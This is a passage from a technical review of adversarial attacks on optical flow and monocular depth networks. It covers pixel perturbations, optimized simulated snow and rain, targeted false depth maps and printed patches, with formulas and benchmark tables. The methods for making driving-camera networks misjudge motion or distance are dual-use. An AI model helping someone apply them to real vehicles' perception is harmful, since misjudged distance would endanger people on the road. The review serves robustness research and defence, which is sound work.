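| SpyNet | 4.54 | 14.19 | 2.25 | 2.05 |
| PWC-Net | 4.28 | 18.99 | 2.99 | 3.38 |
| FlowNet2 | 3.22 | 20.49 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| GMA | 3.59 | 27.17 | 3.81 | 7.22 |
| RAFT | 3.76 | 28.53 | 3.52 | 8.44 |

The universal perturbation shortened RAFT's flow on KITTI by only about 12%, compared with 89% for perturbations made for each image pair. This agrees with the findings of Schrodi and colleagues. Sintel is a partial exception, because the output of RAFT and GMA changed by 7 to 8 pixels, which is not small.

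Patterns made for one network transferred unevenly to others. On KITTI, a pattern made for RAFT moved GMA's prediction by 3.95 pixels but SpyNet's by only 0.46. A pattern made for SpyNet, the weakest estimator of the five, moved every network's prediction by about 2 to 3 pixels. On Sintel, RAFT was vulnerable to all the patterns. One made for FlowNet2 moved RAFT's prediction by 7.78 pixels, nearly as far as the pattern made for RAFT itself.

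### Stability or accuracy?

Schmalfuss and colleagues base their notion of robustness on the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. They therefore compare the attacked prediction with the unattacked one, not with the true flow. Computing the constant exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, and upper bounds are difficult to derive for architectures as different as these, but an attack gives a lower bound.

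The choice of reference flow can reverse a ranking of networks. In the patch tests by Schrodi and colleagues, SpyNet's error against the true flow was about three times RAFT's, but most of SpyNet's error was present without the patch.

Comparing the error before and after the attack can miss a large effect. Suppose a point moves 10 pixels to the right, and the network predicts 15 before the attack and 5 under attack. The error is 5 pixels both times, although the prediction has moved by 10. The stability measure captures this change but not accuracy, so a network that always predicts zero motion would get a perfect score.

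For these reasons, it makes sense to report stability and accuracy separately, as Schmalfuss and colleagues recommend. Benchmarks that use ordinary image corruptions instead of attacks take a similar approach. *RobustSpring* (2025) applies 20 corruptions, such as noise, blur and rain, to the Spring dataset and scores robustness alongside accuracy. *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024) scores each of 33 model variants separately for the stability of its output and its loss of accuracy.

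### The joint ranking

Schmalfuss and colleagues plotted five networks by their benchmark accuracy and by their robustness to PCFA with a zero target and ε = 0.005. The order was much the same on KITTI and Sintel:

- RAFT and GMA were the most accurate and the least robust.
- FlowNet2 and PWC-Net were in the middle on both.
- SpyNet was the most robust and the least accurate.

They take this as a sign that flow networks face a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

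The KITTI ranking may not be a reliable measure of robustness. With a zero target, a fully successful attack moves the prediction by the length of the original flow and no further. The table above suggests that the attack came close to this limit on every network, leaving only 3 to 5 pixels of flow. If so, the score depends mostly on how much motion the network predicted before the attack. SpyNet appears to predict far less than RAFT. Under a universal perturbation, which changes its output by only about 2 pixels, its flow is 14.19 pixels long, about half the length of RAFT's. SpyNet may therefore look robust partly because it predicted less motion to begin with.

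The universal perturbations provide a check because they leave the flow on KITTI far from zero. RAFT and GMA still changed most in absolute terms, but as a share of the remaining flow, the change was 12% to 16% for all five networks and lowest for RAFT. On Sintel, RAFT's output moved about four times as far as SpyNet's. Differences in predicted motion would have to be very large to explain that gap, so the Sintel result is better evidence of a real difference in robustness.

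The two axes of the plot may also show results from different versions of the same network. The accuracy figures are official benchmark scores, which usually come from networks fine-tuned for that benchmark. Schmalfuss and colleagues attacked versions that had not been fine-tuned on KITTI.

### Do accurate networks break more easily?

Five networks are a small sample, but later work has tested many more and used other attacks. *CosPGD* (2023) adapts PGD to tasks with an output for every pixel. Ordinary PGD follows the gradient of the average loss, so a few pixels with very large errors can dominate it. CosPGD multiplies each pixel's loss by a weight based on the cosine similarity between the prediction and the target. In a targeted attack, pixels that already resemble the target get a low weight, so the remaining steps concentrate on the others. The cosine only weights the loss, so the loss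 still depends on the length of the flow vectors.

The broadest comparison is *FlowBench* (Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues, 2025), which tested 57 checkpoints (trained versions of flow networks) on three datasets, under nine adversarial attacks and 23 common corruptions. It consistently found that the methods with the best scores on standard benchmarks are unreliable and do not generalize well. Gains in accuracy since RAFT have evidently not made the networks robust. This does not establish a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because the less accurate networks may be no more reliable.

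A trade-off would be more convincing if it appeared within a single architecture. *Filter dictionaries for optical flow prediction with RAFT*, a 2023 master's thesis, provides a small piece of evidence of this kind. Replacing some of the learned filters in RAFT's update unit with fixed geometric ones made the network up to 20% more robust to PCFA, but less accurate.

Results on natural disturbances are mixed on whether accuracy conflicts with robustness. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Optical Flow Estimation to Corruptions* (2024), an earlier version of *Towards Dependable Optical Flow*, tested 29 model variants and found that absolute robustness depends heavily on a model's initial accuracy, so networks with low error on clean frames tend to have comparatively low error on corrupted ones. Bauer, Bruhn and Schmalfuss (2025), in *On the Generalization of Optical Flow*, tested 20 models on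 six datasets and found that accuracy on familiar data predicted accuracy on unfamiliar data, which also speaks against a simple conflict. But some models generalized better than their accuracy suggested, mainly those that avoid attention mechanisms and work at several scales. Relative to accuracy, generalization has declined in recent years.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from measuring robustness in two different ways. Accurate networks usually have an advantage when robustness is measured as error on the perturbed image, because their error was lower to begin with. That advantage disappears when robustness is measured as the change in a network's output, and recent networks often do badly on this measure. The studies are also not fully independent, since Schmalfuss and Bruhn co-wrote PCFA, *FlowBench* and the generalization study.

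### The live image stream

Schrodi and colleagues conclude that flow networks are robust in practice as long as attackers have no access to the image stream. Even with access, a live attack would be difficult. PCFA would have to complete all 200 backward passes in the roughly 33 milliseconds between two frames, and the attacker would need to know the second frame before altering the first. Each video frame also belongs to two pairs, as the second frame of one and the first frame of the next, but PCFA computes its perturbations for each pair separately. Someone who can write to the stream could also replace the frames, so the main advantage of a faint perturbation is that it is hard to notice.

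In *Distracting Downpour*, Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2023), from the group that developed PCFA, write that small per-pixel perturbations are unlikely to appear in the real world, and they use simulated weather instead.

Worst-case testing is useful even when no one is attacking the system. A developer who wants to know how far a small change can move the output has the weights, the frames and as much time as the search needs. Weak attacks underestimate how far the output can move, so their results are falsely reassuring. When Schmalfuss and colleagues repeated their comparison with FGSM and with a patch, the same networks looked more robust.

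Universal perturbations also weaken the objection somewhat, because an attacker can compute one in advance, on a different network, without seeing the frames it will alter. A pattern computed this way for FlowNet2 moved RAFT's output by 7.78 pixels on Sintel. However, Schmalfuss and colleagues added it to the image files digitally, and an attacker would still have to get it into every frame at the right strength. The effect on RAFT was less than half as large on driving scenes, where it would matter more.

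## Can snow, rain or fog act as an attack on motion estimates?

Weather can serve as an attack only in simulation, because nobody can arrange real snowflakes. A tester can arrange simulated flakes and search for a snowfall that looks ordinary but misleads a network. Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2022) were the first to do this for optical flow, in *Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow*. A year later, they added rain, sparks and fog in *Distracting Downpour*.

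### Building a snowfall

Painting white dots on each of the two frames isn't realistic enough. Between the frames, every flake has to fall a little, shift with the camera and disappear when it passes behind an object. The renderer therefore needs a depth map of the scene and the camera's position in both frames, which Sintel provides. For each pair of frames, it

- scatters a fixed number of particles at random through the visible part of the three-dimensional scene, each with its own shape, transparency and motion
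- draws distant particles smaller and blurs those that are out of focus
- calculates where each particle appears in both frames
- hides particles behind objects and blends the rest into the images.

A particle appears at these two image positions:

q₁ = P(x + δ₁)

q₂ = P(T(x + δ₁) + m + δ₂)

Here x is the particle's starting point in space, m its motion, T the camera's change of position and P the projection onto the image. The attack keeps x and m fixed and adjusts two small offsets: δ₁, which moves the particle in both frames, and δ₂, which moves it only in the later frame. It can also adjust transparency and, in the 2023 version, color.

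The search follows gradients, so every step of the rendering has to be differentiable. Occlusion is a problem, because a flake is normally either in front of a wall or hidden by it, with nothing in between. The renderer replaces this jump with a smooth visibility value:

V = 1 / (1 + exp(β(d − D)))

where d is the depth of the particle and D that of the scene. Schmalfuss and colleagues use β = 250 to draw the images and β = 30 to compute gradients. For a flake 0.01 depth units behind a surface, V is about 0.08 with the first value and 0.43 with the second. The softer transition tells the optimizer which way to move a flake that is only just hidden.

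The objective is the end-point error between the predicted flow and zero flow, plus a penalty on large offsets. The penalty is weaker for distant particles because moving them changes the image less.

### From random to optimized weather

In the 2022 experiments, GMA predicted an average flow of 12.25 pixels with 3,000 randomly placed snowflakes. Optimizing the flakes reduced this to 4.42 pixels. The average fell from 13.29 to 4.54 pixels for SpyNet and from 21.93 to 3.19 for FlowNet2. The networks thus predicted a nearly still scene, although the flakes were falling and the camera was often moving. FlowNet2's high average with random flakes suggests that they had already made it predict motion that wasn't there.

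More flakes made the attack stronger. GMA predicted 8.56 pixels of flow with 1,000 flakes, but it predicted only 2.29 with 5,000. Snow optimized for one network had a modest effect on others. It reduced FlowNet2's flow to 14–17 pixels and GMA's to 10–11, but it worked no better than random snow on SpyNet.

Schmalfuss and colleagues say that a human observer can't tell the optimized snow from random snow. They base this on a visual comparison of the images, in which the flakes have moved only slightly. They report no test with viewers.

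*Distracting Downpour* covers six networks and four kinds of weather. Rain is 3,000 particles with motion blur, sparks are red particles, and fog is 60 large, translucent clouds. Among random particles, large numbers of small, bright, opaque ones disturbed the networks most. Schmalfuss and colleagues measured how far the weather moved each network's prediction from its prediction on the clean frames. The table gives this change in pixels for 3,000 snowflakes on Sintel, next to the change from PCFA, the faint pixel attack, with ε = 0.005.

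| Network | Random snow | Optimized snow | PCFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 11.95 | 16.83 | 11.77 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 10.29 | 16.28 | 13.82 |
| SpyNet | 6.75 | 9.94 | 7.83 |
| RAFT | 5.03 | 10.32 | 12.96 |
| GMA | 4.14 | 9.85 | 12.83 |
| FlowFormer | 3.27 | 7.10 | 14.68 |

Optimization roughly doubled the effect of snow on RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer, and increased it by 40% to 60% on the other three models. Optimized rain and sparks also changed FlowNet2's estimates the most, by about 22 pixels on a subset of 115 frame pairs, and FlowFormer's the least, by about 6 pixels.

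The fog results are harder to interpret. Optimized fog moved RAFT's prediction by only 0.92 pixels on the same subset, whereas random fog moved it by 3.59 pixels on the full dataset. The frames differ, but optimizing fog from a random start shouldn't make its effect so much weaker. Fog may also matter more outdoors than the Sintel scenes suggest. On KITTI, where the team tried only random weather, fog moved SpyNet's prediction by 11.48 pixels, about twice as far as on Sintel. KITTI scenes extend further into the distance, so fog obscures more of them.

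A separate experiment with gray particles compared the properties an attack can change. Shifting the particles moved RAFT's prediction by 8.27 pixels, compared with 3.80 pixels when they stayed at their random starting positions. Changing only their color and transparency moved it by 7.39 pixels. For Robust FlowNetC, SpyNet and FlowFormer, changing color and transparency alone did more harm than changing all the properties together. The search over all properties could have left the positions unchanged, so it missed stronger attacks on these models.

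Adversarial weather is useful for probing the worst case. Testing with random snow estimates how a network performs in a typical snowfall. Optimized snow shows that a similar-looking snowfall can be at least twice as disruptive for RAFT, which an average over random samples would hide. However, an arrangement of 3,000 flakes tuned to one network will practically never occur by chance. Optimizing snow for the Sintel test set can also take several days on a data-center GPU, which is slow but acceptable for a benchmark.

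### Robust to faint changes, vulnerable to snow

The networks' robustness ranking changes with the perturbation. FlowFormer is the network most affected by PCFA and least affected by snow. FlowNet2 is among the least affected by PCFA and the most affected by snow. I-FGSM produces much the same ranking as PCFA. Robust FlowNetC, designed to withstand patch attacks, performs badly against both snow and PCFA.

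Schmalfuss and colleagues conclude that networks that are robust to small pixel changes are particularly vulnerable to weather. The results support this for FlowNet2, but less clearly for SpyNet. SpyNet is much more robust than RAFT under PCFA, but optimized snow changes the two networks' predictions by about the same amount. Part of SpyNet's advantage under PCFA may come from the attack's zero-flow target, which favors networks that predict little motion.

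Much of the difference between the networks is present before any optimization. Optimizing the snow added 3 to 6 pixels for every network, slightly more for RAFT and GMA than for FlowNet2. FlowNet2 therefore seems to have more of a problem with snow in general than with adversarial snow.

The proposed explanation is that the networks estimate flow at different levels of detail. RAFT and FlowFormer detect individual particles, which appear as small circles in their flow fields, and mostly confine each particle's motion to its circle. FlowNet2, Robust FlowNetC and SpyNet produce coarser fields and spread the particles' motion over the surrounding scene. Sensitivity to fine detail may therefore make a network more robust to snow but more vulnerable to PCFA, whose perturbation consists of fine detail. The images fit this explanation, but none of these experiments varied the level of detail within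 a single network.

A network's robustness to one kind of perturbation is therefore a poor predictor of its robustness to another. Someone choosing a network for outdoor use based on the PCFA ranking would have picked FlowNet2 over FlowFormer, which would have been the wrong choice in snow.

### Training on ordinary snow

Adding random snow to training images takes little compute because the snow doesn't have to be optimized. Schmalfuss and colleagues retrained RAFT with random snow in half of the frames from one version of Sintel. Random snow in the test images then changed RAFT's predictions by 0.91 pixels, compared with 4.19 pixels after the same training without snow. For optimized snow, the change fell from 9.93 to 3.76 pixels.

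Some of the benefit carried over to other particles. The effect of optimized rain fell from 8.02 to 5.96 pixels, and that of optimized sparks from 8.47 to 5.68. The effect of fog did not change, perhaps because fog hides the scene without adding many small moving objects.

The retrained network was also slightly more accurate on clean images. Its error fell from 1.642 to 1.589 pixels on the easier version of Sintel and from 3.167 to 3.155 on the harder one. These gains are small and might not recur in a second training run, but training with snow did not reduce accuracy, which adversarial training often does. Putting snow in all the frames gave a little more protection against snow but raised the error on the harder version to 3.384. The team tested the retrained networks only against weather, so it's unknown whether snow training helps against faint pixel attacks.

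### Ordinary bad weather

*RobustSpring*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests networks on 20 ordinary image corruptions that are not optimized against them. It applies each corruption at a single strength. To make the strengths comparable, the team adjusted most corruptions until the image had a structural similarity of about 0.7 to the original, where 1 means identical. For noise, they used about 0.2.

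Sixteen of the corruptions are consistent in at least one of three ways: over time, between stereo cameras, or with scene depth. Frost on a lens changes smoothly from frame to frame, and a brightness change affects both cameras of a stereo pair equally. Snow, rain and fog also follow the depth of the scene. The snow and rain come from an improved version of the *Distracting Downpour* renderer that handles longer sequences and two cameras.

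The next table shows how far, in pixels, four of the corruptions moved the predictions of nine networks. SEA-RAFT and MS-RAFT+ are successors of RAFT, and GMFlow is a transformer that matches features across the whole frame.

| Network | Rain | Snow | Fog | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 63.71 | 39.79 | 1.74 | 1.33 |
| PWC-Net | 40.18 | 39.73 | 16.84 | 2.79 |
| SpyNet | 18.20 | 12.08 | 5.20 | 2.22 |
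| RAFT | 42.41 | 7.16 | 1.97 | 7.43 |
| GMA | 33.00 | 5.30 | 0.84 | 2.81 |
| FlowFormer | 11.13 | 7.92 | 0.86 | 6.56 |
| MS-RAFT+ | 19.99 | 4.69 | 0.91 | 5.70 |
| SEA-RAFT | 16.73 | 8.54 | 1.20 | 1.49 |
| GMFlow | 8.60 | 3.60 | 0.80 | 4.70 |

Rain and snow degraded the estimates most overall, while changes in color and brightness had little effect. FlowNet2 was again the least robust to snow, but it was the most robust to Gaussian noise. Overall, it ranks eighth of nine by the average of the 20 results and third by the median.

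Accurate networks tended to be more stable, but the relationship was weak. This tendency is the opposite of the pattern under PCFA, mainly because weather dominates the average.

Even a perfect flow network would change its output in rain, because the drops move. To measure this effect, the team excluded the pixels that rain had altered, about 90% of the image. The scores changed by at most 5%, so the background estimates were about as far off as the rest. Excluding the snow pixels, about 60% of the image, lowered the scores by up to 25%. Most of the measured change is therefore a real failure to estimate the scene.

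*Foundation Model Driven Optical Flow* (Chanda and Kumar, 2026) combines frozen features from two large pretrained models, one of them Depth Anything V2, but the resulting network is still sensitive to rain and snow. On the same benchmark, rain moved its prediction by 13.0 pixels and snow by 8.9, compared with 0.3 for a brightness change. The network was far more stable than RAFT in rain, but slightly less stable in snow.

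*Towards Dependable Optical Flow* applies 24 simulated corruptions to real footage from KITTI and a handheld camera. Seven of them disturb the relationship between frames, for example by overexposing only one. Its snow is harder to track than *RobustSpring*'s because each frame gets a new set of flakes that share only their direction of motion. Frost and spatter on the lens harmed most networks even more, while fog did much less harm.

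When the team fine-tuned 14 supervised models on 120 clean pairs of KITTI road images, all became more accurate on clean frames, but 13 became less stable in snow. SEA-RAFT's error on clean frames fell from 3.8 to 1.7 pixels, while the change caused by snow rose from 14.0 to 43.6 pixels. For several of the others, that increase was below 2 pixels. A network fine-tuned on clear roads may therefore need to be retested in snow.

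All these tests simulate the weather. In its one check against real conditions, *RobustSpring* found that networks that cope well with its artificial noise mostly also do well on the noisiest KITTI frames. It has no such check for rain or snow. For *Adverse Weather Optical Flow*, Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2024) collected real scenes in rain, fog and snow and labeled the motion by hand. They distinguish rain and snow, which add motion of their own, from fog, which weakens contrast but leaves the scene's motion unchanged. They also doubt that cleaning up the images first is enough, because restoration can smooth away details or leave traces of the weather, and either can disrupt matching between frames. *Event-Based De-Snowing for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports more encouraging results for restoration. It removes snow using an event camera, a sensor that registers changes in brightness,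 and RAFT estimated motion more accurately on the resulting images than on those from the other restoration methods tested.

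## Which image cues do depth networks rely on, and how do digital attacks exploit them?

On a road, two cues help most in judging distance from a single image. A nearer car meets the ground lower in the picture, and it looks larger. Simple geometry gives a distance from either cue:

Z = f · Y / (y − y₀)

Z = f · H / h

Here Z is the distance and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. In the first formula, Y is the camera's height above the road and y − y₀ is how far below the horizon the object meets the ground. In the second, H is the object's true height and h is its height in the image.

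For example, if the focal length is 700 pixels and the camera is 1.6 meters above the road, a car that meets the ground 56 pixels below the horizon is 700 × 1.6 / 56 = 20 meters away. At 28 pixels it is 40 meters away. This method works for any object on flat ground, but it requires the camera's height and angle. The second method requires the object's real size.

van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, tested which cue networks use. They cut cars and other objects out of KITTI driving images and pasted them into other KITTI scenes, as they would appear at one to three times their original distance. In one set of images both position and size changed with distance, and in two further sets only one of them did.

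Four networks, trained in different ways, all still roughly estimated an object's distance when only its position in the image changed. None of their distance estimates changed when only the object's size did, so they placed a car at the same distance even after it was shrunk to a third of its size on the same spot of road.

A network that judges distance from an object's vertical position in the image needs to locate the horizon, and the tested networks did this poorly. Van Dijk and de Croon cropped images at different heights to imitate a camera tilted by two or three degrees. All four networks underestimated the horizon's shift, and their estimated distances to obstacles changed with the tilt. Small horizon errors matter most for distant objects. In the example above, placing the horizon 10 pixels too low turns 20 meters into 24, and 40 meters into 62.

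### Outlines and shadows

A network also has to find an object before it can measure where the object meets the ground. Van Dijk and de Croon studied this step only in MonoDepth, a self-supervised network trained on stereo pairs. Color hardly mattered, since converting the images to grayscale raised the network's average relative error only from 0.124 to 0.130. The error rose to 0.244 when they painted every object in the flat average color of its class, which removes texture and shading.

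MonoDepth still detected a car when the part of the image inside its outline was removed, so it seems to find the outline and fill in the rest. A fridge and a dog pasted onto the road did not appear in the depth map. With a black shadow added under each, MonoDepth detected both, though it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its doors.

The lower edge had to be dark. A black edge at least 13 pixels thick gave a distance within 10% of that for a realistic object, while a white edge failed despite similar contrast with the road. Almost every car in KITTI has a dark shadow beneath it, which is probably why MonoDepth relies on a dark edge.

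### Do newer networks use the same cues?

Mortimer and Wünsche (2023), in *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, repeated some of the experiments on DPT, a transformer-based network. Ground contact was still an important cue, but DPT depended on it less than MonoDepth did. Size alone still had no effect. DPT detected unusual objects, such as the fridge, even when they had no shadow. It had been trained on a large mixture of datasets before KITTI, so the improvement may come from the data rather than the architecture.

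The evidence for foundation models is more indirect. In *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs*, Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2026) made images that isolate one or two cues and asked whether a given object was closer or farther away than the similar objects around it. Answers were better when height in the picture or relative size was available. This pattern probably comes largely from their baseline, Depth Anything V2, because the vision-language models they mainly tested stayed near chance. Relative size here means a comparison between similar objects in the same picture, whereas the pasted cars tested whether a network has learned how big a car should look.

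Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024), in *DepthCues*, trained small classifiers on the internal features of 20 vision models to test whether the features contain information about six cues, including the horizon, shadows and occlusion. Depth Anything V2 came first overall, but no model did well on all six. This method shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it to estimate depth.

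Depth networks also rely on context. In *Explaining Monocular Depth Estimation*, Fischer, Ødegård and colleagues blacked out parts of underwater photographs and measured how the output of two Depth Anything models changed. Relative to its size, a blacked-out region affected its own estimated depth most, but many of the most influential pixels for a given region lay outside it. An attacker may therefore be able to change an object's estimated distance by altering its surroundings.

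### Which pixels carry an attack?

A faint perturbation can mislead a depth network without changing where a car meets the ground or erasing its outline. This is puzzling if the networks use roughly the same cues as people. In *Analysis of Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation Through Adversarial Attacks*, Hu and Okatani (2019) suspected that the attack works mainly through pixels that contain no important cues.

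Ten steps of I-FGSM with a perturbation bound of 0.05 raised an indoor depth network's root-mean-square error (RMSE), which weights large errors heavily, from 0.555 to 1.465 meters. The share of pixels whose predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth fell from 84% to 25%.

A second network was trained to select a small part of the image from which the depth network could still estimate depth with the rest blanked out. On clean images, the depth network's error using only the selected pixels was 0.683. When the image was attacked but only the pixels selected from the clean version were kept, the error was 0.692, so the attack had almost no effect once the other pixels were removed.

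The pixel selection was also vulnerable to attack, although Hu and Okatani had optimized the perturbation only against the depth network. With a weaker, single-step attack at the same bound, the error was 0.696 when the pixels were selected from the clean image and 0.813 when they were selected from the attacked one, because the perturbation had shifted the selected regions.

They conclude that such attacks act mostly through the less important pixels. The perturbation looks random and covers the whole image. They attribute this to the bound in I-FGSM, which limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels can change.

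A simpler possible explanation is that the perturbation was tuned to the full image, so masking most of the image might disrupt it regardless of which pixels carried it. When Hu and Okatani optimized the single-step attack against the depth network and the pixel selection together, the error reached 1.052, about the same as the 1.055 without any masking. The attack could have raised the error by altering the values of the selected pixels or by changing which pixels were selected.

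### Choosing a false depth map

A depth network outputs a number for every pixel, so an attacker can specify an entire false depth map and search for a perturbation that produces it. The same search works for very different goals. In the table, d is the original depth map.

| Goal | Target inside the object's outline | Target elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale the scene | (1 + α) · d | (1 + α) · d |
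| Shift one object | a chosen distance, or (1 + α) · d | d |
| Erase one object | depth interpolated from the outline | d |

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, adapted FGSM, I-FGSM and a momentum version of I-FGSM, which accumulates gradients over the steps. They allowed changes of up to 16 gray levels and took 20 steps. In the targeted attack, they tried to make the network estimate that cars, people and riders less than 50 meters away were 100 meters away.

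The table shows the results of the momentum version in meters, for four networks that differ only in their encoder.

| Encoder | RMSE, clean | RMSE, attack made for the image | RMSE, universal attack | Average object distance, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.22 | 32.37 | 7.17 | 20.76 → 72.35 |
| VGG-16 | 4.42 | 36.23 | 7.50 | 20.57 → 76.47 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.17 | 38.37 | 7.26 | 20.82 → 79.78 |
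| ResNet-101 | 4.70 | 24.52 | – | 21.34 → 56.65 |

The often-quoted shift from 20 to 80 meters is an average over many objects for the most vulnerable network. In a single example, Zhang and colleagues changed a car's estimated distance from 11.4 meters to values between 4.4 and 80.8 meters. The shift to 80.8 meters is a relative error of about +6. They say the rest of the scene barely changed, but they show this only in pictures and do not report the error outside the objects.

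Attacks made for one encoder were much less effective on another. Most of the iterative attacks left the objects at an estimated 23 to 27 meters, although one made for ResNet-18 moved them to about 35 meters on ResNet-50.

### Rescaling, flipping and erasing

Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, used much smaller perturbations. Their main target was the stereo-trained version of Monodepth2, the successor of MonoDepth. With d(x) for the predicted depth of image x and dᵗ for the target depth, they solve

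minimize Σ |d(x + δ) − dᵗ| / dᵗ over δ

subject to |δ| ≤ ξ for every color value

Wong and colleagues tried perturbation bounds ξ of 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, or roughly half a gray level to five gray levels. They left out a loss term from an earlier attack on segmentation that also pushed the output away from the original prediction, because for depth this term makes the attack overshoot its target. If the goal is to move a car from 20 to 22 meters, the term favors a prediction of 30 meters because it is further from the original.

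The next table gives the average relative distance from the target, so a low figure means a successful attack. The middle column, which follows from the definition, gives the unaltered prediction's distance from the same target.

| Target | Bound ξ | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% closer or farther | 0.002 | about 5% | about 1% |
| 10% closer or farther | 0.002 | 9–11% | about 3% |
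| 10% closer or farther | 0.02 | 9–11% | below 0.5% |
| 30% closer or farther | 0.02 | 23–43% | about 1% |
| 45% closer or farther | 0.02 | 31–82% | below 2% |
| Upside-down depth map | 0.02 | – | about 15% |

In a test with 28 people, the average participant noticed only one of 20 images perturbed at the largest bound. Blurring the images weakened the attack but didn't stop it. At ξ = 0.02, the depths predicted from blurred images were still about 3% from a target 10% closer or farther.

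Mirroring the predicted depth map from left to right was possible but took about twice as much perturbation as a 10% rescaling. Turning it upside down often failed, leaving pieces of road and cars at the bottom. When Wong and colleagues gave the network images that were themselves upside down, it still predicted small distances in the lower half, which now contained the sky. This agrees with the pasted-car experiments, since a network that ties distance to vertical position should resist an upside-down target. In a small test of a different network on 20 images of indoor scenes, which vary more in their vertical layout, the upside-down target was easier than the mirrored one.

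Changing one part of a scene is harder than rescaling all of it. When the goal was to move one category of object by 10%, the attack missed the target by about 1% for vehicles and vegetation, but by about 6% for people and traffic signs. If that error was measured only on the targeted objects, the attack achieved less than half of the intended shift for people.

To erase a pedestrian or cyclist, Wong and colleagues set the target depths inside the person's outline by interpolating from its border. The paper shows examples of people disappearing from the depth map but reports no success rate. When the perturbation was restricted to the object's own pixels, some objects disappeared completely and others only partly. Perturbing only the surroundings also removed parts of an object, even though its own pixels were unchanged, which is direct evidence that the network uses context.

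The perturbations concentrated along object boundaries and on the road. This is consistent with a network that relies on outlines and on where objects meet the ground, although a perturbation's location alone doesn't prove which cue it disrupts.

### One pattern for every image

A universal perturbation can never beat perturbations made for each image under the same bound, if both searches find the optimum:

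max over δ of the average of L(xᵢ + δ) ≤ the average of max over δᵢ of L(xᵢ + δᵢ)

The left side has one pattern δ for all images xᵢ, while the right side has a separate δᵢ for each. For depth, the gap between the two sides is large. In the table of results from Zhang and colleagues, the universal pattern raised the error to about 7 meters, while patterns made for each image raised it to between 32 and 38 meters. The gap is probably this large because the outlines and contact points that an attack can exploit are in different places in every image. Erasing a particular car with a fixed pattern is even harder, because the car moves through the frame.

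Better optimization narrows the gap a little. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a segmentation network along with the depth network, the error from universal patterns rose to between 8.6 and 9.8 meters. They trained each pattern for only two passes through the data, so stronger ones may exist.

Mathew, Patra and Mathew (2020), in *Monocular Depth Estimators*, optimized universal patterns to disrupt a network's internal features as well as its output. Across six self-supervised networks, the error rose by 1% to 3% at the lowest strength tested, by 25% to 101% at five times that strength, and by 75% to 234% at ten times. Universal patterns can therefore greatly increase the error, but stronger patterns are also easier to see.

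### Access to the camera's pixels

All these attacks are digital, so the attacker needs write access to the image stream. The strongest results also require the network's weights. The attacker must read an image before making a perturbation specific to it, and attacking a single object also requires that object's outline.

As with optical flow, attacks computed separately for each image are too slow for live video. Wong and colleagues needed about 12 seconds per image for 500 steps on a 2016 graphics card, so even 20 steps would take about half a second. They also found that the perturbations did not transfer between networks, and considered the perturbations harmless outside research. Faster hardware makes speed less of an obstacle, but an attacker would still need access to the video stream.

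Mathew and colleagues consider universal patterns the more realistic threat because they don't depend on the captured image, although the attacker must still add them to every frame.

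## How do printed patches and road markings change predicted distance?

An attacker who can't reach the image stream can still put something in front of the camera. Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, were the first to mislead a depth network this way. They printed patterns that make the surface they cover appear 3 meters or 150 meters away, whatever its true distance. To find a pattern p, they minimize

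L = Σ |F(x, p) − dᵗ| + α · N(p) + β · V(p)

Here F(x, p) is the predicted depth for image x with the patch pasted in, dᵗ is the target distance, and the sum covers only the pixels of the patch. N penalizes colors that a printer can't reproduce. V penalizes large differences between neighboring pixels, because printing and photographing tend to distort fine detail. The weights α and β balance the three terms. The search uses expectation over transformation, with random changes in size, rotation, brightness and perspective.

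Yamanaka and colleagues attacked two depth networks trained on KITTI driving images. The first was trained to reproduce the output of a stereo network. Patches moved its predictions towards the target distance, both in edited images and in photographs of printed patches, and the attack still worked when the patch was tilted by 15 degrees. The second, a supervised network then among the most accurate on KITTI, was less affected. A printed patch designed to look 150 meters away had almost no effect on it near the bottom of the picture but worked better near the top, which fits the earlier finding that depth networks use vertical position to estimate distance. The study shows the results as depth maps and gives no average errors.

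The errors stayed around the patch, unlike those from the optical-flow patches that spoiled half the frame. This is partly because the loss ignores pixels elsewhere, and partly because of the stereo-trained network itself. Yamanaka and colleagues used gradients to calculate which parts of the network's depth map depend on the pixels under the patch, and those parts matched the area where the errors appeared.

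### Moving a whole car

A car with one distant-looking square on it is still mostly a nearby car. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches*, therefore changed the objective to cover the whole object:

minimize E [ average of (1/D)² over all pixels of the object ]

D is the predicted depth, and E averages over random driving scenes and conditions. Because the loss uses inverse depth, pixels still predicted to be close dominate it. A pixel at 7 meters contributes 1/49, sixteen times as much as one at 28 meters, so the search keeps focusing on the parts of the car whose predicted depth has not yet increased. The program pastes a photograph of the car into each scene at a vertical position that matches its size, which keeps these two main distance cues consistent.

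Cheng and colleagues also searched for the best place for the patch. An ordinary mask jumps from 0 to 1 at the patch's border, so it gives gradient descent nothing to follow. They used a soft version with four adjustable edges t, b, l and r (top, bottom, left and right):

m(i, j) = ¼ · [1 − tanh(i − t) · tanh(i − b)] · [1 − tanh(j − l) · tanh(j − r)]

For the pixel in row i and column j, m is about 1 well inside the patch's edges, about 0 well outside them and about 0.5 on an edge. The patch starts as large as the object. A penalty on its width and height then moves the edges inward, one at a time, until the patch covers a chosen share of the object, usually one ninth of the car's rear.

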